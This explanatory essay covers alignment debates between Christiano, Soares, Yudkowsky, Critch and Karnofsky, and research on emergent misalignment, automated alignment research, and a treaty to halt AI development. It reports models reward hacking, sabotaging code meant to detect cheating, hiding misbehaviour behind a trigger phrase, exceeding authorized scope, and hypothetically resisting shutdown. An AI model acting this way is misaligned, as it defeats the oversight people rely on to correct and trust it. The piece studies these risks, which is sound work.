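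He also thinks AI could help people detect faults. Suppose one system proposes plans and another, trained on the same data, helps people evaluate them. If training enables the first to devise a subtle way to seize power, it should also enable the second to recognise it. This is a good answer to the worry that AI systems will become too skilled for people to supervise. It fails if the second system has learned to give evaluations that look right to people whether or not they are, or if the first has information about its plan that the second doesn't reveal.

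Soares, by contrast, predicts a leap: at some point a system will begin to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in them, much as people reached the Moon without having evolved to build rockets. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and expects the system to stop behaving well at the same time.

He illustrates it with an invented company called OpenMind. The company trains AI systems in games and simulations to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to leave the landscape of Minecraft intact. The systems also learn to answer moral questions correctly, and OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. When the systems suddenly become more capable, their training to accept shutdown stops working, although their training to think clearly still works.

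Soares expects the difference because many kinds of training teach the same skills. Accurate beliefs and good plans help with almost every task, so different training environments push a system towards similar ways of thinking. Nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals its developers intended. A system with a false belief about metal will discover the error when its bridge collapses, but one whose goals differ slightly from its developers' can succeed at everything it tries without discovering an error. Good conduct, such as allowing people to switch it off, may also get in its way, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running.

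Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people evolved a liking for sex and good food, and once they were clever enough, they invented contraception. This shows that a system can become more capable without adopting the aim it was selected for. Soares accepts that developers have a better chance of instilling an aim than evolution did, because they can examine the systems they train and adjust their methods.

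He also admits that his view is hard to test. He had said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, and he expects most of the useful warning signs to have appeared already. If Christiano is right, failures before the disaster are more likely, so experiments can provide more evidence. The two views also lead to different work, since gradual training is a plausible safeguard against a slow rise in ability but a poor one against a sudden jump.

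### How far trained conduct has carried

A little training on one narrow task can change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people, while the original model almost never did.

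The same code did not have this effect in a control experiment where the user in the training examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class. This suggests that the model had learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm a user, and applied it to other subjects. In another experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only when a trigger phrase was present. The resulting model gave harmful answers mostly when the prompt contained the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the phrase could easily have judged it safe.

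These results suggest that behaviour a model learns in one setting can spread to quite different ones. This might even be encouraging, if good character spreads as readily as bad. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to undo the misalignment caused by harmful training. But the model had behaved well before that training, so the examples may only have restored its earlier behaviour.

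In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used conditions closer to those of ordinary development. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by RL on real Anthropic programming tasks where those tricks worked. After learning to cheat, the model also became more likely to deceive and to cooperate with malicious users. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

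MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model standard safety training, using chat-style prompts. It behaved well in conversations but continued to misbehave in some tasks where it acted on its own. This is a small version of what Yudkowsky fears, since the model's good conduct did not carry over from chat-style training to a different setting where its skills still worked. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this exercise largely prevented the problem. The model still cheated, but it misbehaved much less in other ways. Developers could find this remedy because the failures were harmless enough to study.

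Most people who use current models see good conduct. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most current models as "pretty well aligned", but expresses serious worry about future systems. The evidence from models that act for long periods is less reassuring. OpenAI's agents had habits of getting around barriers in ordinary tasks, and they carried those habits into a real company's network. In September 2026, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

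Christiano can point out that the tests found the fault before release and the company acted on it, while Yudkowsky can point out that a leading developer had built a very capable system without securing one of the simplest kinds of good conduct. Both are right, but neither point shows what would happen after a jump in ability, because all these models were weak enough for people to catch them. The experiments show that conduct generalizes in ways developers didn't predict, so it is hard to be confident that good conduct will generalize as far as skill when nobody can test it beforehand.

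### Whether anyone should plan such an act

Some critics reject the idea of a single decisive act. Christiano argues that well-behaved AI can reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous other systems are, and taking up the opportunities that a hostile AI would have used to grow quickly.

The arithmetic of repeated risks supports him if the effects of these efforts accumulate. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the total risk over all time is about 19 per cent, even though no single action ended the danger. If the annual risk stays at 10 per cent, the total reaches about 88 per cent after 20 years. Yudkowsky expects the annual risk to rise, because chips and algorithms keep improving and more groups will be able to build dangerous systems. Their disagreement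 is therefore largely about whether gradual defences can improve faster than the number of careless developers grows.

Christiano also objects that a company able to restrict everyone's computers by force could dictate a new world order, and that governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be to do this in secret and how strongly states would respond. Preferring this route to ordinary political influence would require extreme confidence that politics will fail.

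Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that plans to shut down its competitors by force has to hire people who will accept that aim. Other institutions will not trust it, and its staff will suspect one another of disloyalty. Competitors who learn of the plan will fear for their property and even their safety, and race harder. If the company gets a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops it.

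Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that a safe first project would not prevent a later, unsafe one. He denies that the first developer must therefore destroy other developers' hardware. It could instead show its results to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they could help regulate the technology. He favours having some means of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, but he does not want the companies that develop AGI to control it.

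A commenter Critch calls John replied that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, despite plenty of frightening demonstrations and proposals for rules. He expected banning dangerous AI to be harder because the danger is less visible and the profits are far larger. He accepted that planning a pivotal act would cause problems, but thought a lone developer was still many times more likely to succeed than the world's governments acting together. Critch answered that John was judging the act separately from the years of preparation, which would frighten other institutions.

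John is right that a list of harms doesn't show that the alternative would work, but his estimate of a lone developer's chances is no better supported. Another commenter raised the serious objection that governments would regard a developer who burned all the GPUs as an enemy and would rebuild the factories. To prevent this, the developer would need an AI that could hold off every army, or persuade or replace every government. John agreed that burning the GPUs once would not be enough, and suggested propaganda or long-lasting machines that kept destroying new chips. If the developer needs these further abilities, Yudkowsky's gauge may underestimate the power required, and both halves of his dilemma become harder to escape.

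In a later essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggested that many people and institutions could bring about the same change through a series of acts. This takes more coordination, but he thought it might be more feasible and carry less extreme risks. Each step would also require less of any one AI system.

### Having AI do the research on alignment

Christiano's first alternative to a pivotal act, using AI to advance alignment research, is now the main one. It would not require an attack, but it depends on a similar kind of transfer. Developers can train a system on research tasks with a clear score, but they want it to do research whose value nobody can measure.

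How well that works depends partly on whether people can recognise good research that they could not have done. Yudkowsky doubts that people can check an AI's plan for a pivotal act, or its solution to alignment. Christiano thinks this is overconfident, because in almost every field of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than producing it. That is true of a proof or a faster program, but less clearly true of a claim that a future system will behave well in situations nobody has seen, where the decisive test comes too late.

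Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, discussed a specific version with Soares in late 2022. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes a deliberately simple and fairly safe thought experiment. Developers build a model about a thousand times as large as GPT-3 and train it to predict text. They then use about ten episodes of RL to make it act exactly as a particular alignment researcher, called Alice, would. Karnofsky and Soares assume that the model can do her work.

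Both agreed that a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe, but Soares thinks the actual model would be useless or dangerous. It could first learn superficial habits, such as moving on to the next part of a network after finishing one. But when Alice runs out of instructions and has to rethink the project, those habits no longer predict what she does. The model then has to learn more general patterns, such as identifying obstacles, keeping options open and reconsidering the goal. Those patterns are useful for almost any goal, including a harmful one.

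The model would get much less practice at observing Alice's limits. She does not murder a stranger for research money, but neither would a selfish person who feared prison, so the text gives the model little evidence about whether Alice cares about the stranger or only fears prison. On a new problem, the model will notice and correct a bad research habit because the habit stops its progress, but it has no similar reason to correct a mistaken idea of Alice's values.

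Karnofsky doubts two steps in this argument. He suspects that a realistic amount of training could teach a model to avoid obviously terrible actions, which requires much less than teaching it everything people value. He also thinks a system could do excellent alignment research while remaining limited in other ways and without rethinking its own aims. Soares was about 85 per cent confident in his view. Karnofsky could imagine reaching about 70 per cent after more thought, but he did not trust Soares's reasoning as much as Soares did.

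Karnofsky and Soares roughly agreed on what kind of evidence would matter. Karnofsky said Soares should change his mind if an AI trained by familiar methods became the main contributor to a serious alignment paper, while still seeming silly in other ways and rarely reflecting on its goals. The paper would have to really engage with the problem rather than rely on a clever trick. Soares warned that they might disagree about which papers qualified, because he considers much existing alignment work hopeless.

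A 2026 study by Wen and colleagues is relevant to this test. Its Claude agents beat human researchers on a recognised alignment problem, but the agents had an automatic score to guide them, and little of what they found carried over to a production model.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without an automatic score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

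Two projects are a very small sample, since agents whose work deserved acceptance half the time would still fail both a quarter of the time. Authors may also be harsh judges of other people's answers to their own questions, and the questions came from AI research in general, not specifically from alignment. Even so, the pattern fits Wen and colleagues' result and the gap between writing code and finishing useful software. Training with automatic checks seems to have made agents good at engineering before it made them good at judging what is worth doing.

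Strong engineers would still help, but the work left to people limits how much. If engineering takes up a share f of a research project and AI makes that part s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f = 0.6 and s = 20, the factor is about 2.3. Even instant engineering would raise it only to 2.5. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least 90 per cent of it, including much of the judgment that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' projects seemed to lack. Limited systems could therefore plausibly speed up alignment research moderately, but it is much less certain that they could help finish it before competitors build something dangerous.

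### An international halt

MIRI now prefers an option that needs no powerful AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty to stop the development of superhuman AI. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to hold more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. States would have to enforce the limit everywhere, destroying data centres that exceeded it if diplomacy failed.

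Such a treaty would have much the same purpose as burning all the GPUs, but governments would carry it out openly with methods they already have. It would not depend on an AI's skills or good conduct generalizing beyond its training. It would also avoid Christiano's objection to one company holding overwhelming power, and most of Critch's objections to secret plans. John's objection still applies, since governments that could not agree to ban dangerous virus research would have to agree on something much more expensive.

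A treaty would also have to keep up with better algorithms. In his original list, Yudkowsky warned that restraint by the leading developers only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, after ten years eight GPUs could do what had once taken more than 8,000. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to ban the publication of research that makes AI more efficient, but inspectors would find such research much harder to monitor than a building full of chips.
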